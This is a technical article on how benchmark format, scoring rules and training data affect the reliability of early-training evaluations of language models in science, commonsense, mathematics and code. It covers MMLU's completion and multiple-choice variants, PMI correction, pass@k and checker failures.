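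If small models score near chance on standard MMLU throughout early training, they may not have learned any science yet. Yagoubi and colleagues argue that their experiment rules this out, because a model that had learned no science would gain nothing from science-rich text. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a single pair of runs, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the educational text from those of the code and mathematical pages. Familiarity with academic prose could explain part of the gap, but it should raise the probability of the three wrong answers as well as the correct one.

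Some changes in training data affect commonsense scores, as Hugging Face's trials with two web collections showed. But HellaSwag scores differed little among the 25 corpora in *Signal and Noise*. Although the test has low noise, the 150-million-parameter models ranked only 74.3% of pairs of corpora in the same order as the larger models did.

Finished models can do well on one ability and poorly on another. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 3-billion-parameter base model by researchers in Shanghai and compares it with seven other base models of 2.4 to 7 billion parameters. OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter predecessor to Olmo 3, had the highest HellaSwag score of the eight, 80.5%, and the lowest score on HumanEval, a programming test, 16.8%. YuLan-Mini, with 2.4 billion parameters, had the lowest HellaSwag score, 68.6%, and the second-highest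 HumanEval score, 66.8%. Scores across the eight models spanned 12 points on HellaSwag and 54 on MATH. The models differ in size, data and other ways, so the comparison cannot show what caused the gaps, but ranking them by HellaSwag would have revealed almost nothing about their ability to write programs.

HellaSwag is therefore a good way for developers to check that a training run is working properly. If the score stops rising in the first 100 billion tokens, something is probably wrong. But developers need a science test to find out whether a change in the training text has taught the model more science.

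### School science, and passages that contain the answer

ARC-Easy is the strongest candidate among the established science tests. Its curve is fairly smooth, it separates the 25 corpora well, and it responds to science-rich data. SciQ scores almost as well in the first column (0.846), but 82% of its prompts leak the answer, so that figure has to be read differently.

Suppose a model simply picked the candidate that appeared in the passage and guessed among the four when none did. If the wrong candidates never appeared in the passages, it would score about

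0.82 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.865

or 86.5%, without knowing any science. Yagoubi and colleagues think that the leak may explain why SciQ gives small models such a clear signal. That fits the result for SQuAD, where the answer is always in the passage by design and the signal-to-noise ratio is high. Models learn to find and repeat a phrase from nearby text fairly early. Part of SciQ's rising curve is probably this skill, which belongs with reading rather than with science.

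The organisers' leakage check is crude because it only searches the prompt for the text of the correct answer. It can flag a short answer that the passage mentions for an unrelated reason, and it misses passages that give the answer in different words. It also doesn't apply to tests that list the options, where the expected answer is only a letter. Even so, 82% is far too high to be mostly coincidence. The organisers excluded leaked questions from competition entries. Anyone using SciQ for early testing can go further and leave out the passages, which makes the test harder but makes it a test of science again.

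Within science, some subjects are easier to track during training than others. TII's retrospective includes results from Shaikespear, one of the winning teams, which scored parts of MMLU in the completion format. The STEM questions had a signal quality of 0.905, and the rest had 0.964. Medical exam questions from another collection reached 0.933, and a set on computer science reached 0.792. The team observed that wordier question sets tended to produce smoother curves.

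Shaikespear's own collection of university quiz and exam questions did much worse, with a signal quality of 0.40. Many of the questions used symbols defined in an earlier part of the exam, and the set mixed simple recall with difficult calculations. The team suspects that the model quickly learned the easy questions and never managed the hard ones, which would make its score rise and then stall. This is one flawed collection, but together with the MMLU split it suggests that knowledge expressed in words is easier to measure early than knowledge that requires symbols or calculation.

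### How the order changes with more training

Work on larger models confirms most of this order for small runs and then reverses part of it. To build the test suite for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues measured how much training a model needs before each benchmark becomes useful. They evaluated 70 openly available models and 25 models from an earlier study of how scores grow with size. Their largest trial runs, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, used about 6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of the pretraining computation for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Accuracy on mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests is near chance at that scale, so for small runs they replaced it with bits-per-byte, a probability-based score.

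To find which tests measure similar things, the same team collected 23,000 scores from the 70 models and grouped benchmarks that ranked the models in similar orders. They then adjusted the groups by hand so that each contained tests of one format, and split the multiple-choice tests into scientific and non-scientific ones. The need for a manual split suggests that finished models rank in much the same order on science questions as on other knowledge questions, presumably because larger and better-trained models do better on both. The web-against-science experiment could separate the two because it changed only the training text and kept model size and design fixed. The final grouping has no separate commonsense group. PIQA is grouped with the humanities questions from MMLU, and HellaSwag, WinoGrande and LAMBADA are grouped with quizzes and reading tests.

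Commonsense tests lose their lead as models grow. *Signal and Noise* reports ratios for openly available models at four levels of training computation, with at least eight models at each. Between the levels of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one, HellaSwag's ratio fell from 39.8 to 8.2 and PIQA's fell from 14.2 to 5.0. MATH's ratio rose from 2.3 to 10.2 over the same range, which put it ahead of HellaSwag. These ratios aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because the openly available models differ in design as well as in data. This probably explains why HellaSwag's ratio at the smallest level is more than three times its ratio for the 25 corpora.

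Qin and colleagues saw a similar change within a single run. They tested their 3-billion-parameter model on 19 benchmarks every 5,000 steps, or about every 21 billion tokens at the start of the run. Scores on the general group, which included HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and MMLU, levelled off within the first trillion tokens. Scores on the code group and the combined science and mathematics group kept improving over all 6 trillion tokens of the first stage. They improved faster after 4 trillion, when the team raised the share of code and science text. The team credits the new mixture, but it also began lowering the learning rate then, which often raises scores by itself.

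The general group mixes commonsense with academic knowledge, so its plateau does not show exactly when HellaSwag stopped being informative. For this model, though, most of the later progress was in mathematics, science and code. Its MATH score rose from 22.0% at the end of the first stage to 62.8% after 2 trillion more tokens, many of them from worked questions and answers. The general group's average changed far less, so a developer who relied on it would have missed most of that improvement.

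## Why do science questions work better as completions than as multiple choice?

MMLU's signal quality is more than three times as high in the completion format as when the prompt lists the options. The E2LM organisers used the same models and questions in both cases, so the gap comes from the format. Early in training, a model can often give the text of the right answer a higher probability than the text of the wrong answers, but it can't yet choose the matching letter.

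### One question in three formats

One MMLU question asks for the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q. The degree is roughly how many times larger the system of fractions becomes when these three square roots are added. √2 and √3 each double it, and √18 adds nothing because it equals 3√2, so the degree is 4. The options are 0, 4, 2 and 6, in that order.

| Format | What follows the question in the prompt | What the program scores |
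|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A. 0, B. 4, C. 2, D. 6, then "Answer:" | The letters A, B, C and D |
| Completion | "Answer:" only | The texts 0, 4, 2 and 6 |
| Hybrid | 0, 4, 2, 6 as a list without letters, then "Answer:" | The texts 0, 4, 2 and 6 |

To answer a multiple-choice question from knowledge, a model has to work out the answer, find it in the list and produce the letter next to it. In the completion format, the prompt doesn't list the alternatives and the model doesn't need to produce a letter. The hybrid format, which Qian and colleagues also tested, lists the alternatives but scores the answer text, as the completion format does.

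Small details can matter in the multiple-choice format. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens, so the "B" in the list may not be the "B" the model has to produce. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard procedure from the Allen Institute for testing base models, puts a space before each letter in the list so that the two match. It also uses five hand-picked worked examples per test and balances their answer letters, avoiding sets with, say, four A's and one B.

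### The same questions with and without options

Yagoubi and colleagues plotted both versions of MMLU for models of all three sizes. With the options listed, scores were often near chance and did not distinguish the models by size or design until around 180 billion tokens, when the wide 3-billion-parameter model began to score clearly higher than the others. On MMLU-var, larger models scored higher throughout, and scores also differed between models of the same size but different design.

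Standard MMLU's ranking consistency, 0.574, is also well below MMLU-var's and not far above that of a random order. But the claim about design is less well supported than the claim about size, because the early order of the two 1-billion-parameter models on MMLU-var did not last.

MMLU-var comes from *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), which describes an Allen Institute model that has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion of them for any one token. This version of MMLU includes zero to five worked examples.

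The E2LM comparison is strong evidence that the format matters, but it does not show which part of the multiple-choice prompt makes it work less well. The answer letters, the longer prompt or the presence of wrong answers could each be responsible.

### Tying an answer to its letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can answer with letters, using questions that require no prior knowledge. Each prompt states a fact, such as that corn is yellow, then asks for the colour of corn and lists four colours with letters. The model only has to find "yellow" in the list and give its letter, a skill researchers call symbol binding. Every model compared answered all the questions correctly when the prompt had no list and asked for the colour itself, so a model that fails the lettered version fails because of the format.

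They also moved the correct answer through all four positions and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the same letter scores 25%. This control matters because weak models can strongly prefer one letter, as Gu and colleagues point out. Such a model would also score about 25% on MMLU, however much science it had learned.

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the colour test on checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo base model. Accuracy rose from close to chance at 80,000 training steps to close to 100% at 100,000. Some of the checkpoints that passed still did badly on harder multiple-choice tests, so the model learned to use answer letters separately from learning what those tests require it to know.

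Even after a model passes the colour test, its preference for the right letter can be weak. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps the model usually ranked the right letter first, but by a small margin that grew large only with much more training. When the margin is small, a slight change in the weights can change the answer. This is probably one reason multiple-choice scores fluctuate between checkpoints even after a model has learned the format.

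The same team looked for the parts of the network that choose the letter. They ran a question through the finished assistant version of the model and recorded each layer's output. They then reran the question with the correct answer in a different position, replacing one layer's output with the recorded one. Replacing the output of layer 24 of 32 was enough to change the model's letter, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for the effect. A few heads in later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter. Attention heads can copy information from one place in the prompt to another, which a model must do to find an answer in a list.

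These experiments used fully trained models and questions the models answered correctly. They support the view that choosing a letter depends on a small, specialised part of the network, but they don't show what a 1-billion-parameter model is missing after 50 billion tokens.

### When models learn the format

Gu and colleagues tested an April 2024 version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo on MMLU in both formats during training. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion training tokens, while completion accuracy was already rising. After that, the multiple-choice score overtook the completion score, which levelled off.

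Other models learned the multiple-choice format at different times. The wide 3-billion-parameter E2LM model learned it at around 180 billion tokens, less than half as many as the larger OLMo needed. Yagoubi and colleagues suggest 1 trillion tokens as typical. Gu and colleagues tested 15 finished base models on MMLU. The 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM2 did better with the options listed, while Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, both more than four times its size, did better with completions. Neither size nor the number of training tokens alone determines whether a model has learned the format, so the training text probably matters too.

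This is a problem for a developer who compares data mixtures. Models trained on two mixtures might learn the same amount of science, but one might learn the letter format sooner because its mixture contains more quizzes with answer keys. That model would score higher on an early multiple-choice test, and the developer could mistake its familiarity with quizzes for scientific knowledge. The developer can guard against this by running the colour test, which has only 105 questions, on each checkpoint. Until a model passes it, a low multiple-choice score is weak evidence about what the model knows.

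Later in training, the advantage reverses. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored near chance in the multiple-choice format and above it in the completion format. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with the options listed and 69.0% without them. Completion scores can also understate differences between strong models. In one published set of ARC-Challenge completion scores, Llama 2 13B got 59.4% and Llama 3 8B got 60.2%. In a published set of multiple-choice scores, they got 67.6% and 78.6%.

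On commonsense tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, strong models' multiple-choice scores caught up with their completion scores but did not pass them. The answers on these tests are already natural continuations of the text, so showing the model the alternatives adds little.

In the *OLMES* standard, Gu and colleagues recommend scoring every model in both formats and keeping the higher result. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute did the same for its OLMo 2 models. This gives each model a fair chance, but it can mean comparing scores from different formats. For example, StableLM2 scored 40.4% on MMLU with the options listed and the original OLMo 7B scored 40.5% with completions, but that does not mean they know equally much. Within a single run, the reported score can start rising faster simply because the higher result now comes from the other format. Using completions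 throughout is simpler for comparisons in the first 200 billion tokens.

### Correcting for length and familiar wording

Completion scoring has biases of its own. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters, as Hugging Face does, corrects for the length of an answer. But common words also start with an advantage over rare ones, whatever the question is. To address this, a developer can subtract the log-probability that the answer would have without the question:

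score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | "Answer:")

The second term measures how likely the model is to write that answer after only the word "Answer:". Researchers call this correction pointwise mutual information (PMI).

Suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the atmosphere. The probabilities below are invented, and the character counts include the space before the answer, as in *OLMES*.

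| Answer | Probability after the question | Log-probability | Log-probability per character | Probability after "Answer:" alone | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nitrogen | 0.12 | −2.12 | −0.236 | 0.00002 | 8.70 |
| oxygen | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.230 | 0.0001 | 7.60 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.076 | −2.58 | −0.172 | 0.00005 | 7.33 |
| argon | 0.02 | −3.91 | −0.652 | 0.000005 | 8.29 |

The three rules give three different gases. The plain log-probability is highest for oxygen, the most familiar. The per-character score is highest for carbon dioxide, because "dioxide" is almost certain once the model has written "carbon", and those extra characters raise the average. Only PMI gives nitrogen, because the question makes nitrogen 6,000 times more likely and oxygen 2,000 times more likely.

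PMI has a weakness too, because it divides by very small probabilities. If the model gave argon a probability of 0.000002 after the bare "Answer:" instead of 0.000005, argon's score would rise to 9.21, the highest of the choices, and the model's answer would change from right to wrong.

The choice of scoring rule usually matters less than it does in this example. Gu and colleagues compared four rules on their 15 models: no correction, division by tokens, division by characters, and PMI. On MMLU, PMI gave the highest accuracy for eight models and division by characters for seven. They chose characters for MMLU because PMI needs an extra calculation. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points compared with picking the best rule for each model. They kept PMI for tests with unusual answer wording, such as ARC-Challenge, where an option might be "whirlpool bath" rather than "bathtub".

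A correction can raise accuracy without being sound. Dividing each answer's score by its length in characters slightly improved some models' accuracy on BoolQ, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no". Gu and colleagues therefore apply no correction to BoolQ.

It is also unclear which scoring rule produced the E2LM results for MMLU-var. Muennighoff and colleagues divided each answer's score by its length in characters. TII's retrospective describes the plain sum, but Yagoubi and colleagues' appendix reports length-normalised accuracy for the comparison of the science-rich and web-only models. Anyone reproducing the benchmark should try both the plain sum and length normalisation.

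### Eight choices across 26 models

Qian and colleagues judged formats by the quality of their signal, because accuracy is not the best way to judge an early test. They tested 26 models, including the six Norwegian models with the reversed rankings. Each had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text, which was either native web pages or machine-translated from English.

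The team ran 80 tasks, varied eight choices in how to test the models, and scored the combinations on monotonicity, non-randomness and ranking consistency. To judge each choice, they compared pairs of setups that differed only in that choice. An option's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which it did better, averaged over the three measures. They then repeated the analysis on three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from up to 15 trillion tokens of training.

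| Choice | Better option for the 2-billion-parameter models | Win rate | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Completion | 76% | 61% |
| Score for each question | Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Worked examples | Five, not none | 70% | Five still better |
| Length or wording correction | Per character | 55% | Per character still better |
| Number of prompts | Several; a single prompt won 37% | – | A single prompt won 35% |
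| Averaging | Over all tasks, not by category first | 56% | All tasks still better |
| Rescaling of task scores | No consistent winner | – | No consistent winner |
| How the model writes answers | Random sampling, not the most probable token | 64% | Not tested |

The multiple-choice format won 20% of its comparisons among the small models and 38% among the larger ones, and its win rate on ranking consistency rose from 33% to 71%. This fits the OLMo results, in which the format becomes useful once a model has learned it. The evidence on larger models is limited because there are only three of them, and the comparison of formats covers only Finnish and Norwegian.

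PMI separated models from chance well, with the highest win rate of the three corrections on non-randomness (66%). But its curves were less steady, and it won only 18% of its comparisons on monotonicity. A plausible reason is that PMI is sensitive to tiny probabilities, as in the argon example.

The hybrid format helps separate the effect of the letters from the effect of listing the options. Qian and colleagues gave each format an average score between 0 and 1, based on how its setups ranked among all setups. For the small models, completion got 0.62, hybrid 0.54 and multiple choice 0.36. Removing the letters but keeping the list recovered most of the difference between multiple choice and completion, as one would expect if symbol binding were the main obstacle. The comparison isn't exact, because the hybrid score comes from Norwegian alone and the other two average Norwegian with Finnish.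 For the larger models, hybrid was the best of the three formats in Norwegian.

The two setups that gave reversed rankings of the Norwegian models differed in format, the score for each question, averaging, correction and rescaling, so the reversal is not evidence about format alone. Each setup also had a serious weakness, according to the team's own results. The completion setup counted right answers, a scoring method that won only 6% of its comparisons for small models, and the other setup used the multiple-choice format.

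In the multiple-choice setup, a model could raise its score by giving all four letters more probability, even if it could not identify the right one. In that setup, the web collection MADLAD-400 fell from first place to last among the training texts, while two of the machine-translated collections moved from the bottom to the top. Neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing training text.

Qian and colleagues then combined the best option for each choice into one setup. It ranked sixth among the 264 setups that all four languages shared, scoring 0.93 overall against 0.95 for the best. So a developer can make each choice separately and lose little. But the team acknowledges that a setup can do well on all three measures and still test only a narrow ability.

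### What completions leave out

Completions could also be measuring a narrow ability, that of writing plausible text. The benefit of science-rich text on MMLU-var is some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation, but wording must decide some questions. A developer can estimate how many by removing the question and scoring the answers after "Answer:" alone. If a model gets 32% that way on a four-option test, 32% is a better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing. Anyone who computes PMI already has the necessary probabilities.

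Some questions also make little sense without their options. "Which of the following is a noble gas?" is usually fine, because the model only has to give neon a higher probability than oxygen, even if its most likely answer would have been helium. "Which of the following statements about enzymes is false?" is a problem because the correct answer is a false statement, and a model that learns more about enzymes may give that statement a lower probability and so do worse. Gu and colleagues give "none of the above" as an example of an answer the format cannot handle properly, since the prompt lists no other options to rule out.

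Part of Llama 3 70B's 25-point loss on ARC-Challenge may come from questions like these. Completions also don't measure the useful ability to compare options and rule some out. Neither limit matters much for a 1-billion-parameter model that scores around 33% on MMLU, because it is far below the ceiling. But unsuitable questions still shrink the measured gains. If a tenth of a test stays at chance whatever the model learns, a gain of 10 points on the rest raises the overall score by only 9.

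One remedy is to test a strong, fully trained model in both formats and remove the questions it gets right when choosing a letter but wrong when scored on the answer text. With Llama 3 70B, this would remove at least a quarter of ARC-Challenge and could leave a test of simple recall, so it is better to review the flagged questions and rewrite those that only need clearer wording.

Rewriting the field-extension question as a completion cannot help. It removes the answer letters, but the model still has to solve the problem. A model that can't do the algebra will choose between 0, 4, 2 and 6 largely by how often each digit follows "Answer:" in its training text.

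## Why are mathematics and code harder to measure early?

On GSM8K or HumanEval, the model must write a whole solution, which a program marks right or wrong. Early in training, nearly all the solutions are wrong. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the OLMo 2 team tracked mathematics and code only after mid-training, because small models did no better than chance on both. A score near zero can have several causes, which call for different remedies. If the test has too many steps, a developer can replace it, but changing the test won't help if the model has seen almost no mathematics.

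### Errors multiply across steps

A word problem usually takes several steps, and one mistake is normally enough to spoil the final answer. If a solution has k steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p whatever happened before, then

P(whole solution right) = pᵏ

| Steps in the solution | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 81% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 24% | 66% |
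| 8 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 43% |

On eight-step problems, a model whose success rate per step rises from 0.5 to 0.7 gains about 5 points on the test, while a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 gains 37 points. A model can therefore get much better at individual steps early in training while its score barely changes.

The formula assumes that steps are independent and that every step of every problem is equally hard. Multiplying still works without those assumptions if each factor is the probability of getting that step right given that all earlier ones were right. The formula's weakness is that it uses a single p for the whole test. Suppose a model succeeds at 0.5 per step on half the problems and at 0.9 on the other half. Its average is 0.7, but it solves about 22% of the eight-step problems, not 5.8%, and almost all of those come from the easier half. Scores on a test of mixed difficulty will therefore rise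 above the floor earlier than the formula predicts. Models also sometimes correct a mistake, or make two that cancel out, so a wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer.

The size of a step can also change during training. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on arithmetic problems with the working written out in Indonesian. The working followed GASING, a school method that calculates from left to right, the same order in which a language model writes. They blocked the model's attention to one part of the working at a time and measured how much less probable the later text became, to see which parts mattered. This test and two other ways of inspecting the network showed that the model first learned the written procedure and later learned to produce intermediate results without going through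 every step. So k can shrink during training while p rises, which makes the formula better for explaining why early gains are hard to see than for forecasting a score.

### Answers that the checking program cannot read

A model can also do the mathematics correctly and still get no credit. On the egg problem from the first section, where the answer is 31, a base model might write "36 − 5 = 31" and then, because it has learned to continue text, add a new question about a boy with 14 marbles. If the checking program takes the last number in the output, it reads 14 and marks the answer wrong. Other outputs reach the length limit before giving an answer, or give the answer in words when the program expects digits.

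Some published scores are below random guessing, most likely because the scoring program could not find an answer in most of the model's outputs. Qin and colleagues tested eight base models on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test with around ten options for most questions, by having each model write its answer after five worked examples. Random guessing would score roughly 10%, but OLMo 2 7B scored 1.7% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 3.2%. OLMo 2 could answer questions of this general kind, since it scored 28.4% on MMLU-Pro, which also has up to ten options and which the team ran in the same way.

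*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on an Allen Institute model that combines attention with recurrent layers, contains a similar oddity in its comparison of ten base models. Nemotron 3 Nano, an NVIDIA model trained on 25 trillion tokens, had the lowest MATH score, 4.6%, while xLSTM, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 11.3%. Yet Nemotron 3 Nano averaged 53.2% on the report's mathematics suite and ranked fourth of the ten on a separate set of mathematics problems from DeepMind. A mismatch between the model's way of writing solutions and the MATH checker could explain this pattern, but weak mathematics can't.

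These are finished models. One that has seen only 50 billion tokens, few of them worked solutions, is even more likely to fail in this way. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, provide a controlled example. They trained a 152-million-parameter model on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms:

- worked examples in the same layout as the test
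- single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176
- calculations described in words
- calculations written as lines of code

The test had 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order the model never saw in training. Starting from a checkpoint that solved 17 of them, the team continued training with either one form of arithmetic or the same amount of randomly chosen data removed. The model then solved 148 problems with random data removed, 139 without the code, and 144 without the verbal descriptions. Without the worked examples it solved none, so practicing the same kinds of calculation in the other forms was not enough. The worked examples may also have taught the model to chain operations, so their layout may not be the whole cause.

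A developer can look for this problem by recording how many outputs contain a readable answer. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs do, and 10 of those are right. The ordinary score is 10%, but accuracy among readable answers is 25%. If a later checkpoint gives 80 readable answers with 20 right, the ordinary score has doubled while accuracy among readable answers has stayed at 25%. The model probably improved mostly at finishing answers, although accuracy among readable answers is also biased, because models tend to finish the easier problems. Reading twenty outputs by hand takes a few minutes and will expose most checker failures.

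Having models write out their answers can also reveal differences that don't appear when a program only compares the probabilities they assign to possible answers. On MMLU, Qin and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B scored 0.2 points above Qwen 2.5 3B by the probability method, but 2.9 points below it when the models wrote their reasoning and answer. The 0.2-point lead is too small to count as real, so the models are better described as tied by the first method. The team attributes the 2.9-point gap to the larger amount of question-and-answer text in Qwen's pretraining, which would have taught it to produce answers as well as recognise them.

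### Too few problems to see a difference

HumanEval has only 164 problems. A model that passes 3% of them has solved about five, and its score has a standard error of

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 164) = 0.013, or 1.3 points

The model's true pass rate could easily be half the measured rate or nearly twice it. Comparing two models problem by problem on the same test removes some of the noise, but not enough at such low scores. Suppose model A solves five problems and model B solves eight, including four that A also solves. That leaves one problem that only A solved and four that only B solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time.

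A developer would need to test each model on about 1,300 problems, eight times as many as HumanEval has, for a gap between pass rates of 3% and 4.5% to be twice its standard error, if the models are tested on separate samples. A score of zero on HumanEval also gives little information, because a model with a true pass rate of 1.8% would still fail all 164 problems one time in twenty.

Adding test problems can't separate models whose true score is zero, even when they differ in an important way. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on web text and another on code, with no arithmetic in either. Neither model solved any of the 200 test problems. After both received the same 800 steps of training that included arithmetic, the model pretrained on code solved 130 problems and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Code had prepared the model to learn arithmetic faster,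 but a developer looking only at the earlier scores would have concluded that the choice of text made no difference.

### Many attempts at each problem

Developers often ask a model for several answers to the same problem. To do this, they let it choose each token at random according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

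pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

so a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%. In practice, a developer generates n answers, counts the number c that are right, and calculates the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 right answers out of 200, pass@1 is 1%, pass@10 is 9.8% and pass@100 is 75%. The developer averages these values over all the problems.

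Sampling many answers to each problem helps in two ways early in training. A larger k in pass@k raises scores above the floor, which makes differences easier to see. Pass@1 also becomes steadier when estimated from many samples, because a small change in the weights can flip a single answer from right to wrong but only slightly changes the number right out of 200. Sampling doesn't make up for the small number of problems, though, and it takes a lot of compute. Two hundred attempts at each HumanEval problem means running 32,800 programs for every checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues ran 17.2 million generated programs while developing Olmo 3, up to about 1,500 at a time.

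*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) applies repeated sampling to GSM8K early in training. It compares ordinary models with models trained to predict the next two or four tokens at once, and reports how often the right answer appears among 1, 10 and 100 samples. After 200 billion tokens, the two-token model was clearly ahead of the ordinary one, but after 500 billion the ordinary model was ahead. The paper suggests that predicting several tokens helps a model learn step-by-step reasoning from limited data, but is a disadvantage once the model has learned it. Repeated sampling can therefore show a difference between two early models that does not predict which will be better later.

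Pass@k is also less trustworthy for mathematics than for code. A model that guesses at random among 50 plausible whole numbers, one of which is right, would have a pass@100 of 87%, whereas random text almost never forms a program that passes several tests. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained on 160 billion tokens of web text and then on mathematics, before fine-tuning on worked problems. The model averaged 12.8% on two mathematics tests when scored on its single most probable answer, 14.2% when scored on the most common of 16 sampled answers, and 34.5% when a problem counted as solved if any of the 16 was right. The majority vote is harder to pass by luck, so a developer who samples mathematics answers should report it next to pass@k.

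### Matching an answer and running a program

A mathematics checker checks only the final answer. It may have to treat 0.5 and ½ as the same, and it gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound solution. When a model scores only 1% or 2%, lucky guesses may account for much of the score, since many answers are small whole numbers. A code checker runs the program against tests, so it accepts any correct solution. But if the program has a missing bracket or a wrong function name, the model gets no credit for the problem, even if the idea was right.

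Wrong programs can also pass the tests. EvalPlus adds many more tests to the HumanEval problems, and all eight models that Qin and colleagues compared scored 2.9 to 6.9 points lower on it than on the original tests.

HumanEval and MBPP both test whether a model can write Python functions, but their prompts differ. A HumanEval prompt contains the function's first line and a description of what it should do, so a base model only has to continue the file. An MBPP prompt describes a basic task in a sentence, usually with three tests that show the expected function name and results. Qin and colleagues added three worked examples to the MBPP prompts and none to the HumanEval prompts.

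| Model | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 16.8 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.2 | 36.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 59.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| daVinci-LLM 3B | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| YuLan-Mini 2.4B | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 71.5 | 51.4 |

The two models weakest at coding scored higher on MBPP than on HumanEval, while five of the other six scored higher on HumanEval. This suggests that scores rise above the floor sooner on MBPP, probably because its tasks are simpler and its prompt gives more help. That alone does not make MBPP the better early test, because a test must also separate models. The eight finished models' scores spanned 55 points on HumanEval and 45 on MBPP, but neither range shows how well the tests separate models early in training.

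MBPP and HumanEval can also lead to different conclusions about data. Qin and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens with two versions of their code data, one filtered by simple rules and the other also by a language model. The second version scored 3.4 points higher on MBPP and 0.3 points higher on HumanEval. The team suggests that basic programming benefits more from clean examples than harder programming does. However, 3.4 points is 17 of MBPP's 500 problems, about one standard error for the difference between two scores on separate samples of problems. Without repeated runs, the result is weak evidence that the language model filter helps, or that it helps basic programming more than harder programming.

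Mathematics and code scores are not interchangeable either. Among the ten finished models in *Olmo Hybrid*, Kimi Linear had the highest mathematics average, 68.5%, but only the seventh-highest code average, 30.3%. A developer who combined the two into one reasoning score would miss this difference and could not tell whether a model needed more mathematics text or more code.

### When the mathematics and code arrive

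Most web text contains little mathematics or code, and many developers save the richest material for mid-training. A low score before that point may mean that the model has not yet been trained on much of the subject. Consistent with this, introducing the material earlier raises the score earlier.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens of Dolmino, the Allen Institute's mid-training mixture, after increasing the share of mathematics, code and other structured text. This model, the baseline for a new training method, scored 35.8% on GSM8K, 42.2% on MATH, 32.8% on HumanEval and 50.2% on MBPP, all far above the floor. It scored 40.4% on MMLU, lower than on MATH. Qin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model reached only 22.0% on MATH after 6 trillion tokens. The two models differ in size and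 the teams used different prompts, so the gap does not isolate the effect of data. But it still shows that mathematics and code can be learned early, and that the usual order of abilities partly reflects the order in which developers present the text.

Qi and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained some versions on about 50 billion more tokens, mostly or entirely from mathematical pages. They fine-tuned every version on the same kind of worked mathematics problems, which should have removed most of the difficulty with answer format. GSM8K-Platinum is a version of GSM8K with a corrected answer key.

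| Further training before fine-tuning | GSM8K-Platinum (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| 50 billion tokens of mathematics | 19.3 |
| 1.6 billion web, 48.4 billion mathematics | 16.2 |
| 8 billion web, 42 billion mathematics | 21.0 |
| 16 billion web, 34 billion mathematics | 15.2 |

The model trained without mathematical pages still scored near the floor after learning the format, so format was not the only obstacle. The models trained with mathematics scored two and a half to three and a half times as high. Qi and colleagues conclude that repeating a small amount of web text, about 5% by their account, works best. But the scores fall, rise and fall again as the web share increases, which looks more like variation between runs than a real optimum. Only the gap between the model without mathematics and the others is large enough to trust.

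In the same experiment, the model's average score on HellaSwag, PIQA and similar tests gradually fell as it trained on more mathematics. Anyone who watched only those tests would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

The form of the training text matters as well as its subject. As Qin and colleagues' model neared 6 trillion tokens, its progress in code and science slowed, so the team tried two ways of continuing from the same checkpoint. Raising the proportions of code and science text barely helped, while making 30% of the text questions and answers led to much higher scores on code and science benchmarks.

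Some of that gain probably came from practice on problems resembling the test. The question-and-answer collection included 138 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics that a strong model had written based on questions in benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH. A jump in MATH scores after training on such data therefore reflects both better mathematics and greater familiarity with the benchmark. When developers compare early data mixtures, both effects should favor those that contain this material.

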